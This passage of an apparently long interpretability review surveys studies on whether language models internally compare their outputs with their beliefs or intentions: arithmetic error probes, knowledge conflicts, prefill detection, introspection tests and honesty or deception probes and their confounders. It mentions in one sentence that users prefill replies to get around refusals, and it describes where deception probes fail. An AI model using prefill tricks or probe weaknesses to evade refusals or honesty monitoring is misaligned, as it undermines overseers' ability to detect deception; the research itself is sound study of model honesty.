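Researchers could delete the candidate subspace and check whether the model still corrects itself after real mismatches. If it does, the subspace probably wasn't responsible, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Researchers could also move activations within the subspace and record how the output changes. If the feature is genuine, activations from real mismatches should already be in the region where the model corrects itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern for ordinary subject-verb agreement. But for the carry and the gender rule, the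 inputs differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other.

Researchers disagree about whether a patch is misleading because it uses directions the model ignores. As *Parasite Features* recounts, Makelov and colleagues (2024) called such patches illusions, and Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers don't read. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object instead to joining two causally unrelated directions, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. They also caution that finding a parasite doesn't show that the real feature is absent, because the model may store it non-linearly.

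Parasitic subspaces would be harder to build if the experiment measured the model's answers to two opposite questions. A researcher could ask the model whether its last answer matched what it believes and, in a separate run, whether it contradicted what it believes. Patching m from 0 to 1 should change "yes" to "no" for the first question and "no" to "yes" for the second. A subspace that merely combines an unused m signal with a preference for "yes" would fail on one of them.

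## Do language models detect conflict between a stated answer and what they know?

Arithmetic is a convenient way to test whether an ordinary language model compares a stated answer with its own, because researchers can easily check which sums the model gets right. A model that always completes "5 + 8 =" with "13" should be able to detect that "5 + 8 = 16" is wrong. Small models often miss the error, apparently because they check the written numbers against each other rather than against the sum they would produce.

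### Checking one written number against another

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on short word problems with worked solutions. The models judged each solution by completing a sentence with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". Some solutions had an error in the sum, some had an error in the final answer, and some had the same wrong number in both places. Every model could do the sums itself with 100% accuracy.

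The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent. A model got credit only if it both rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct version.

| Written solution | Do the two results agree? | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 Mini 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | no | 60.5 | 99.0 | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | no | 59.0 | 98.5 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
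| 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | yes | 12.4 | 3.4 | below 41 | 41.0 |

A model can find the error without doing any arithmetic when the two stated results disagree. If the same wrong number appears twice, the model has to compare it with its own sum, and accuracy drops sharply, from 99% to 3% for Qwen2.5-Math.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find the parts of each model that do the checking. This method approximates patching and estimates how much each connection between components affects the choice between "valid" and "invalid". Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce that choice. The circuits for the two error positions overlapped heavily. In Qwen2.5, the 49 connections they shared reproduced about 80% of the model's preference for the right word for both positions.

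Many of these connections involve attention heads in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. One head in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 attends from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum if the two digits are the same. The sums and final answers are all between 10 and 19, so their first digits always match. For "5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples", the head links the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. For "5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples", it links both pairs of digits, as it does for a correct solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads like this consistency heads. They also found heads that respond to digits that differ, much like the discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

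A patching experiment made the models behave as if the two numbers disagreed when they were the same. The researchers ran Qwen2.5 on solutions with the same error twice, but gave six consistency heads the attention patterns from a solution with an error only in the sum. The model rejected many of the solutions it had accepted before. The other three models also improved substantially, and patching randomly chosen heads served as a control. This resembles the test for a mismatch feature, which turns on the mismatch m while the belief b and the assertion s still agree. But the heads compare two written numbers, neither of which is the model's belief. The researchers also made the patched patterns more than three times as strong as the originals, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, but not how much they normally contribute to it.

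### The sum comes after the check

The six consistency heads in Qwen2.5 are in layers 12 and 13 of 28, too early to use the sum that the model can compute. Bertolazzi and colleagues found the circuits that do the addition mostly in higher layers, and linear probes could read the correct result only there.

The researchers tested this explanation by supplying the sum earlier. They took Qwen2.5's activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. After reading the "1" in "16", the model is predicting the next digit, so its late activations should encode "3". Adding them at the next position makes both the computed "3" and the written "6" available before the middle layers run. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by around 81%. This must mean percentage points if the increase effectively closed the gap, as the researchers say. Accuracy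 on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall markedly, and the other models showed a similar trend.

The middle layers can apparently use the computed sum if they receive it in time. But the order of the layers doesn't fully explain the failure. Qwen2.5 has six layers after layer 22, and an attention head in one of them could retrieve the computed digit and compare it with the written one. These models evidently have no such head, or make little use of it. Larger models, which Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test, may differ. The solutions were also part of the prompt, so the models were judging someone else's assertion.

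### Two answers in one activation

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied a model's own errors. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327 + 471 =" and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. Half of the 800 sums were ones the model got wrong. The researchers looked only at the first digit of the result, where most of the errors occurred.

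A probe that outputs the digit as a single weighted sum did badly, probably because the model arranges the ten digits roughly in a circle. A circular probe takes two weighted sums and converts them into an angle:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x), digit = 10 θ / 2π.

In the last few layers, this probe predicted the digit the model was about to output with about 92% accuracy. When Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of probe to predict the correct digit, its accuracy also exceeded 90%, even though the model got half of the sums wrong.

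A probe might achieve this by reading the two numbers in the question and adding them itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes at layer 5, which could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes couldn't read the correct sum until much deeper in the network, so they were probably not doing the addition. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer than that the network represents it cleanly.

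They then built five detectors to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. Three use one probe for the model's answer and another for the correct answer, and report an error if the two digits differ. The fourth uses the difference between the angles of two circular probes that are trained together. The last is an MLP trained directly to predict errors. Most of the detectors were over 90% accurate in the late layers, and some came close to 95%.

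As with separate probes for belief and assertion, this accuracy doesn't require the network to compare anything, because the researchers' code makes the comparison. If both probes are right 92% of the time and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine digits, checking whether they agree detects the model's errors with 91.5% accuracy on balanced data. The accuracy could be higher if the two probes tend to make the same mistakes.

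The MLP detector could also make the comparison itself, or learn which sums are difficult, such as those that involve carrying. None of the five detectors is a linear probe for error, so the results are consistent with a model that stores a mismatch, one that makes the comparison only when needed, or one that never makes it.

Sun and colleagues used the MLP detector to check 685 steps in the model's solutions to word problems, without intervening on the activations. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, and they asked the model to redo each one. With the best prompts, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. So even if the correct digit was present in the activations, a warning rarely led the model to output it.

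### When a passage contradicts memory

A model's knowledge can also conflict with a document in its prompt. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du et al., 2024) was an early attempt to find this conflict with probes. The researchers first recorded the model's answer to each question without any document. They then gave it a passage that supported either this answer or a different one, and trained linear probes at the last position of the prompt to tell which kind of passage the prompt contained. The conflicts came from three datasets, NQSwap, Macnoise and ConflictQA.

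On NQSwap, probes for conflict did no better than chance on the early layers of Llama 3 8B. Their accuracy rose above chance around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32, then declined slightly. After layer 14, the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks predicted conflict much less well than the residual stream did, so those later blocks may have added little new information about it.

The probes may have detected a name that clashes with the rest of the passage, rather than a conflict with the model's memory. NQSwap creates its conflicting passages by replacing the name of the correct answer with another name. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), an incoherent replacement makes a passage look implausible, while a fluent passage supporting a false answer does not. One could test this explanation by making the same replacements for questions that the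 model can't answer. If the probes still detect a conflict, they are responding to something other than a disagreement with memory.

Zhao and colleagues trained another set of probes, using only the conflicting passages, to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. The accuracy of these probes rose until layer 16, two layers after the conflict probes peaked. The researchers suggest that the model first detects the conflict and then selects which source to use. The order is consistent with this account, but one signal can become readable before another without causing it.

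The second set of probes comes closer to detecting a mismatch between belief and output. Every passage in that dataset contradicts the answer the model gave from memory, so an answer taken from the passage contradicts it too. But because no passage agrees with the model's earlier answer, a probe can succeed by detecting that the model is copying from the passage. The passage may also have changed the model's belief, in which case its output matches what it now believes.

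The companion paper by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, adds a causal test using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The researchers picked features that were more active when the model answered from the passage and others that were more active when it answered from memory. They could push the model towards either source by adding one group and removing the other, which shows that the features affect the choice of source. The researchers didn't select these features for detecting conflict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the conflict signal.

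### Suppression without comparison

A model could also follow a passage because the passage stops it from recalling the fact. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found evidence for this in models that accept both text and images. They gave the models a false statement about a famous person, building or artwork, then asked a question that identified the subject by name or by picture. When Gemma 3 12B was asked which country a building was in, it gave the remembered answer 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% if it showed a picture. The gap varied greatly between models and questions, and the larger Gemma 3 27B had almost none.

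MLPs at the position of a name normally help retrieve facts about it. When Paraselli and colleagues prevented the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. This shift largely disappeared when they also restored the MLP outputs from the ordinary run, so the statement had evidently been weakening recall through those MLPs. When a picture replaces the name, the network takes longer to identify the building, and the suppression seems to come too late.

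Suppressing a memory doesn't require comparing it with anything, although Paraselli and colleagues describe this suppression as attention detecting the potential conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which reading a passage led six models to abandon a known answer over 60% of the time, whether or not the passage was relevant. To show that the conflict triggers the suppression, researchers would have to repeat the masking test with true or irrelevant statements. If any passage can suppress recall, the model may never retrieve the belief it would need for a comparison.

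Two other papers intervene on directions for conflict. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) takes the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a conflict, at the layer where the angle between the two averages is largest. Adding this direction at the last token shifts the model between remembered answers and answers from the prompt. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) finds that conflict is linearly separable and steers models at a layer sensitive to it. These interventions come closer to testing the conflict signal, but the difference between two sets of prompts can include anything that varies with the conflict, such as how strongly the activations encode the false answer. Changing that would shift the model between sources even if it never compares them.

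A model's answer is poor evidence of whether it detected a conflict between the prompt and what it remembers, because the question's wording and unrelated text can both change which one it follows. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model gave the remembered answer by as much as 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells before the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%, but unrelated text had the opposite effect in some other models.

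Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the models' final output step to the activations at every layer, a method called the logit lens. The remembered and stated capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which roughly matches the layers where Zhao and colleagues' probes could predict the choice of source. This analysis also only read the activations and did not intervene on them.

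### Errors that stated confidence misses

In these conflicts, the false statement came from the prompt. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote conversations in which a model solves an arithmetic problem in two to four steps, then replaced one of its earlier replies with a wrong one, so that the error looked like the model's own. Some wrong results were off by one or ten times too large, and others came from using the wrong operation, unit or percentage.

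Linear probes distinguished conversations with an error from those without one in all five model variants, with an AUC above 0.98. The models' responses gave almost no sign of the errors, and four of the variants did not hedge in any of their 258 conversations. When Goel and colleagues asked the models for a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two extremes, and the models were wrong about equally often at both.

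The probes may have learned what correct numbers look like, even though this result suggests that the model detects its mistake without reporting it. Most of their accuracy was already present after the first layer, which added about 0.4 to the AUC. It seems unlikely that one layer could have worked out the right result and compared it with the written one, since Bertolazzi and colleagues found even single-digit sums only in higher layers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units, size and length can all reveal the label.

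Probes trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth had an AUC above 0.91 every time, so they aren't just recognising particular types of error. They could still be recognising typical correct results, which come from the same templates and lists of numbers in training and testing.

The probes also couldn't predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUC 0.47 to 0.53). This is weak evidence that the models ignore the signal, because the probes gave nearly every conversation with an error a high score, leaving little variation to base predictions on. In another test, the researchers had the model regenerate the wrong reply. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of conversations instead of 96% to 100%, but the final answers hardly improved. They had little room to improve, since the planted errors had lowered accuracy by only four to eight percentage points. Goel and colleagues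 claim only that the signal is decodable, and they leave interventions on the activations to future work.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for errors that models make themselves. On a set of maths problems, a linear probe on Qwen2.5 3B predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUC of 0.95, while the model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. After only the first step of the solution, the probe had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the words.

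A signal that appears before any error is unlikely to come from comparing a false statement with a belief. It could instead reflect how hard the problem is. Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong attempts still got higher error scores from the probe, by 0.55 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 3B. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65, so most of the probe's success probably came from differences between problems.

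Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal. Subtracting the error direction improved accuracy by at most four percentage points, and mixing in activations from correct solutions made the output incoherent. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a three-million-parameter model they trained to solve number puzzles. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94, but no direction they found consistently improved the model's reasoning.

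These interventions test whether changing the signal makes a model better at maths. If the signal only records that something has gone wrong, this is the wrong outcome to measure, because deleting the record wouldn't correct the mistake. Changing the signal should instead affect the model's stated confidence or whether it goes back to fix the step. The puzzle model would suit such a test well because it outputs "BACK" when it abandons an approach. Researchers could add the direction for "the target is out of reach" while the target is still within reach, and see whether the model outputs "BACK".

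## Do language models compare what they said with what they meant to say?

When Goel and colleagues planted wrong replies in a model's side of a conversation, the model almost never commented on them. Other researchers ask the model directly whether it meant the planted words. They call it prefilling when someone other than the model writes part of its reply. Some users prefill replies to get around refusals, since a model that appears to have started complying may continue.

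The network processes a prefilled word like any other token in the model's turn. To recognise that it didn't write the word, the model has to compare it with something, such as the reply it was going to give, the reply it would give now, or its usual style. The first comparison closely resembles the mismatch m, with an intention in place of the belief.

### Planting the thought as well as the word

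*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Each model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and had to name the word it thought of. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered that it was an accident.

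He then repeated the test, but added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence preceding the planted word. To get this vector, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The model was about to talk about bread at that point, so the vector is a reasonable stand-in for a plan. With the vector added, Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word significantly less often across 50 pairs of sentences and words. In one case it invented a reason why the sentence had suggested bread, then backed away from it as too strange.

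Lindsey counted only the drop beyond what a vector for some other random word produced, so the effect depends on the vector matching the planted word. The vector also has to be added before that word, since adding it afterward, at the question about whether the model meant the word, had no similar effect. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. These comparisons use the layer and strength that worked best for each model, so they overstate the typical effect. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was slightly past the middle of the network.

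So the model's answer depends on its earlier activations as well as on the words in the conversation. It is less clear whether those activations are an intention. The vector is added to the activations at the sentence's tokens, so it may just make the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible answer to the original request. Lindsey tested whether the vector had overwritten the text by checking whether the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with the wrong thing.

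### Swapping the question in the model's memory

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a more elaborate test on Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote pairs of requests on eight topics. One in each pair was vague ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other was specific ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). The model had to answer, analyse its answer, and then judge whether someone had prefilled the beginning. They told the model that the chance of a prefill was 50%.

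The intervention uses the key-value cache. For every token it has processed, a transformer stores keys, which determine how much attention the token gets, and values, which attention passes to later tokens. Information from earlier tokens reaches later ones only through this cache. G. and Lindsey replaced the entries for the vague request with entries from the specific one. This doesn't change the wording of the answer, and if they make the swap after the answer, it doesn't change the activations on the answer's tokens either.

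| Beginning of the answer | Verdict with the original cache | Verdict after swapping in "Describe haggis" |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own choice of food | not prefilled | prefilled |
| "Haggis is", written by the researchers | prefilled | not prefilled |

The same swap has opposite effects in the two rows, so it can't just be pushing the model towards one verdict. The verdict depends jointly on the cached request and the answer, in the XOR pattern a comparison would produce.

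The swap caused false alarms in all eight topics, counting a topic if the swap worked from at least one starting point in the reply. Starting at the first token worked in only five topics, but a swap that early can also change what the model writes next. To test whether a swap could also suppress a correct alarm, G. and Lindsey used the five topics in which a short prefill reliably raised the alarm. The model's probability for "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the other four topics.

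G. and Lindsey take this as evidence that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens. In a separate experiment consistent with that interpretation, Llama answered each vague request 50 times, and its choices were much more concentrated on a few topics than its base model's. But the cache also contains the request. After the swap, the later layers process a question about haggis followed by an answer about, say, pizza, and the model could reject the answer because of that mismatch, without any stored plan.

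A misfit between question and answer can't be the whole explanation, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food" and the model flagged it anyway. The model may have been reacting to the phrasing, since "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin and the instructions told the model to look for unnatural phrasing. A cleaner test would use two wordings of the vague request that lead the model to choose different foods. Either food would answer either request, so swapping the caches would change the plan without creating a misfit.

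### A comparison made late

The swap still works if it begins only when the model starts to analyse its answer. By then the model has already processed every word of the answer with the original request in its cache. If it had compared each word with its plan as it went and later relied on a stored result, the swap would not have changed the verdict.

This is what one would expect if the model compares on demand. In that case, a probe on the answer might find no sign of a mismatch, even though the model could report one a few sentences later. The evidence doesn't rule out an earlier comparison that the model makes but doesn't use for its verdict. The model may also do some of the comparison in the analysis it writes between the swap and the verdict.

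### Surprise

G. and Lindsey also studied a relation that language models seem to track continually, between the token a model predicted and the token that came next. The surprise of a token is

S = −log P(token),

where P is the probability the model had given it. The entropy H of the prediction is the surprise to expect on average if the model picks the token itself. Suppose a model gives "open" a probability of 0.7 and "closed" 0.3. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, "open" has a surprise of 0.36 and "closed" 1.20, and the entropy is 0.61.

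A surprising token tends to make the next prediction less certain. By adding single tokens to a fixed text, G. and Lindsey found that

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β,

where H′ is the entropy of the next prediction and a is positive. The constant β was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in chat format, where the model becomes more certain even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

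To find surprise inside the network, they grouped activations from layer 21 of 80 by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise end raised the entropy of the model's output, and pushing them towards the low-surprise end lowered it. Although no token had changed, the model reacted as if it had read a more or less surprising one. This resembles the patching test for a stored mismatch.

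Curves for entropy itself were just as easy to find. But moving the activations over a range of 0.93 nats along the curve for the upcoming prediction's entropy changed the entropy of the output by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats. The model represents its own uncertainty there but does not use that representation to set how uncertain its output is.

However, the surprise signal may not be a true comparison. Layer 21 can read only what earlier layers computed at the previous token, and the model doesn't finish its prediction until layer 80. So the signal must depend on either an early version of the prediction or something correlated with surprise, such as the word's rarity. Researchers could check this by placing the same word in contexts where the model gives it high and low probability. G. and Lindsey also leave open how the signal changes the entropy.

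Even if models register surprise at a prefill, their verdict apparently doesn't depend on it. Prefilling "Haggis is" after the vague request raised the entropy of the rest of the answer, compared with the same words after the specific request, and the same happened in all eight topics. To test whether the verdict depends on this, G. and Lindsey calculated what attention would output at each layer with the original cache and with the swapped one. They split the difference into a part within the subspace spanned by their surprise and entropy averages and a part perpendicular to it. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the perpendicular part reproduced the full effect of the swap.

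The late swap also shows that surprise at the prefilled words is not enough to make the model report a prefill. The swap leaves the activations at those words unchanged, including any surprise recorded there, but the model stops reporting a prefill.

### Detecting that something is wrong

Models may notice only that their activations are unusual, without comparing an output with an intention. The best support for this comes from experiments in which researchers inject a concept and ask the model whether it detects an injected "thought". In Lindsey's version, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

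Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Its wrong answers were "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly changed detection, but the model then mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or late layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly and then guesses its content. Some of the detections are doubtful, because at one setting an injection also led Qwen to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

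*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traces the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to a circuit in its MLPs. Certain features promote the answer "no" by default. Injected concepts activate many other features, each sensitive to a different direction, and these suppress the default. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected injections in both of two opposite directions. A threshold on a single direction can't detect both, but an absolute value such as |b − s| can. Largely separate circuits in later layers name the concept.

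Evidence suggests that some of the content remains available. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then asked it to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine. Under the most favourable of 24 prompts, late layers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which concept it was. "Programming" was identified correctly 99.9% of the time, while "cats" and "bread" never were. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this may show only that the injected activity persists, not that the model recognises it as an injection. They also report that the models tested by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) couldn't reliably distinguish an edit to their activations from a matching change to the input.

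A general anomaly detector doesn't explain the prefill results nearly as well. Adding a "bread" vector to a sentence about a painting makes the activations more unusual, and so does filling a cache with entries from another conversation, so an anomaly detector should raise more alarms in both cases. Yet in both experiments the model became more willing to claim the planted words, as long as the intervention matched them. The false alarms in the cache experiment are weaker evidence, because any cache from another conversation might have caused them. Swapping in the cache of an unrelated request, or of a specific request for the food the model had chosen, would help settle this.

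A model could also compare its output with its plan without being able to report the plan. Lindsey suggests that something like the concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku could check a planted word against the planned one. The attention score would depend on both words, but the head might pass on only how well they match. The model could then report that it hadn't meant to say "bread", but not what it had meant to say.

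### Style and preference

Ordinary prefills, with no change to the activations, give models simpler clues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as text it hadn't written, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

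Models also often returned to their usual preference without flagging anything. When the insertion was an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases, and in another 4% it flagged the turn but went along with it. When the insertion was the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging anything in 12% of cases, and flagged the insertion but went along with it in 28%. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affects whether models flag the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affects whether they abandon that preference.

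Neither response requires the model to consult a plan. It can recognise a foreign style by comparing the text with how it generally writes, and it can return to indie games simply because it would choose them if asked again. In a test on coding tasks, the software had left hidden formatting tags in some of the inserted messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often it disowned the messages. Detection rates alone are therefore weak evidence of whether a model compares its words with its intentions, so the interventions on activations matter.

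### What a model intends and what it believes

If a model lies, its output matches its intention but contradicts its belief. For example, it might believe that the pharmacy is open, plan to say it is closed, and then say so. In the table, the belief is always "open".

| Planned answer | Output | Do plan and output differ? | Mismatch m |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | no | 0 |
| open | closed, prefilled | yes | 1 |
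| closed | closed | no | 1 |
| closed | open, prefilled | yes | 0 |

If a model only ever plans honest answers, only the first two rows occur, and a detector of unintended words gives the same results as a detector of dishonest ones. To separate them, researchers would have to give the model a reason to lie and then prefill the truth. The experiments on planted words and topics don't do this. They hardly involve belief, because neither "bread" as a response to a sentence nor the choice of haggis is true or false. Surprise has the same limitation, because it may be low for a lie that the model has planned.

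These experiments also didn't isolate a direction for "I didn't mean to say that". Lindsey's vector encodes a particular word, and the cache swap replaces everything the model has stored about a request. Both change one side of the comparison, and the model then computes the result. G. and Lindsey mention a more direct candidate, a "self" vector that Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found in Llama 3 8B. Steering with it makes the model more or less likely to claim that it wrote a text. The vector could encode a match with the model's own style, or just a tendency to claim authorship, and neither is a comparison with what the model meant to say.

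## Do honesty and deception probes read a mismatch or something simpler?

Linear probes can often separate a language model's honest replies from its dishonest ones, but they may do so without reading a mismatch feature. A probe learns whatever fits its labels, and in most honesty datasets the label "dishonest" coincides with something simpler than a conflict between the belief b and the assertion s. For example, the sentence may be false, or the model may have been prompted to lie.

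### Labels that follow the instruction

Honesty directions go back to representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) developed to find directions for concepts such as honesty. As von Klinski and colleagues describe it, the honesty probe uses true scientific statements, each shown once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. The probe's direction is the main way the activations differ between the two versions.

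The statement is the same under both instructions. If the model knows that the statement is true, belief and assertion always agree, so the labels depend only on the instruction. The method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so it reads the activations while a model told to lie could still be planning a false ending. The direction may therefore capture an intended mismatch, but a direction for "the prompt asks for lies" would fit the labels equally well.

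Other probes have labels that depend on the reply. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) used pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that repeats information from the system prompt and one that contradicts it. Cooney and colleagues told a model to answer questions about cities honestly or deceptively, then asked "Did you lie?" and trained a probe on the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".

A simpler method puts true and false statements, including negated ones, in the model's turn, which fills all four cells. For example, the statements could be that Krasnodar is in Russia, is not in Russia, is in South Africa, or is not in South Africa. If the model knows where Krasnodar is, the second and third statements contradict its belief.

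### True and false replies from the same character

Von Klinski and colleagues tested nine linear probes based on earlier work, including these, on models that play characters with false beliefs. They collected 8,916 replies to yes-or-no questions from three models. Each model answered every question once as the ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a phrenologist. The right answer is "yes" about as often as "no", so the replies fall into all four cells.

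In the first version of the test, every false reply follows a character's prompt and every true reply follows the assistant's, so a probe can succeed by detecting role-play. The researchers then placed both replies after the character's prompt. They also built three smaller tests in which the false reply has another feature that usually goes with honesty: it is the more likely reply, it fits a character's belief, or it obeys a formatting rule. In the formatting test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]".

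The table shows how often a probe on Llama 3.3 70B ranked a true reply as more honest than a false one (the AUC).

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | False reply is likelier | False reply fits character's belief | False reply obeys format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements, with the instruction varied | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
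| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus answers that disobey | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the formatting test, eight of the nine earlier probes did worse than chance, most by a wide margin. This includes the probe trained on true and false statements, although its training data contain no formatting rule to break. Its direction may respond to anything wrong with a reply, in form as well as content. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to treat dishonesty as a kind of disobedience, so the two overlap in the activations. But the probe trained on contradictions of the prompt scored 0.989 on the same test in Gemma 3 27B.

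The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" under an instruction always to answer "no". The training data include both answers and label "yes" as honest, so in these examples answering honestly means disobeying the instruction. The perfect scores on the three smaller tests are not very surprising, as the researchers admit, because they designed the training data to remove those shortcuts. The scores with the characters are more informative because the training data contain no role-play. The average AUC with the characters was at least 0.900 in all three models, although the AUC for a Harry Potter wizard in Gemma 3 was only 0.693.

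The training data for this probe cover all four cells, and the instruction conflicts with the label. The probe's success with the characters is therefore good evidence that the network combines its belief with the content of the reply. But von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the assistant's belief is correct, so every reply that contradicts the belief is also false.

### A probe that may follow the character

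When a true and a false reply both followed a character's prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.328 on Llama, so it usually rated the true reply as the lie. When the same two replies followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, it scored 0.991. The probe can therefore rate the same reply as honest or dishonest depending on who is supposed to be speaking.

A comparison with the character's belief would give this result, because a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is contradicting himself. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a lie must contradict what the model believes in that context, so the probe might even be right. Asking "Did you lie?" may also lead the model to compare its reply with a belief, which it might not otherwise do.

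One of the smaller tests counts against this reading. Its prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The probe's scores tracked whether the answer was arithmetically correct rather than whether it matched Nora's belief, with an AUC of 0.993. But a one-line description of Nora's view may not get the model to adopt it, whereas a flat-earther prompt changes how the model answers. The reversal could also come from other features of a flat-earther's true reply, which is out of character, less likely, and contrary to the instruction. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe passed all three smaller tests but still scored only 0.171 with the flat-earther and the other characters. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably confounders they haven't found.

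### Does it matter who makes the statement?

The serious alternative to a mismatch feature is a feature that is active for any sentence the model represents as false. If someone other than the model says the false sentence, this feature would still be active, but a mismatch feature would not.

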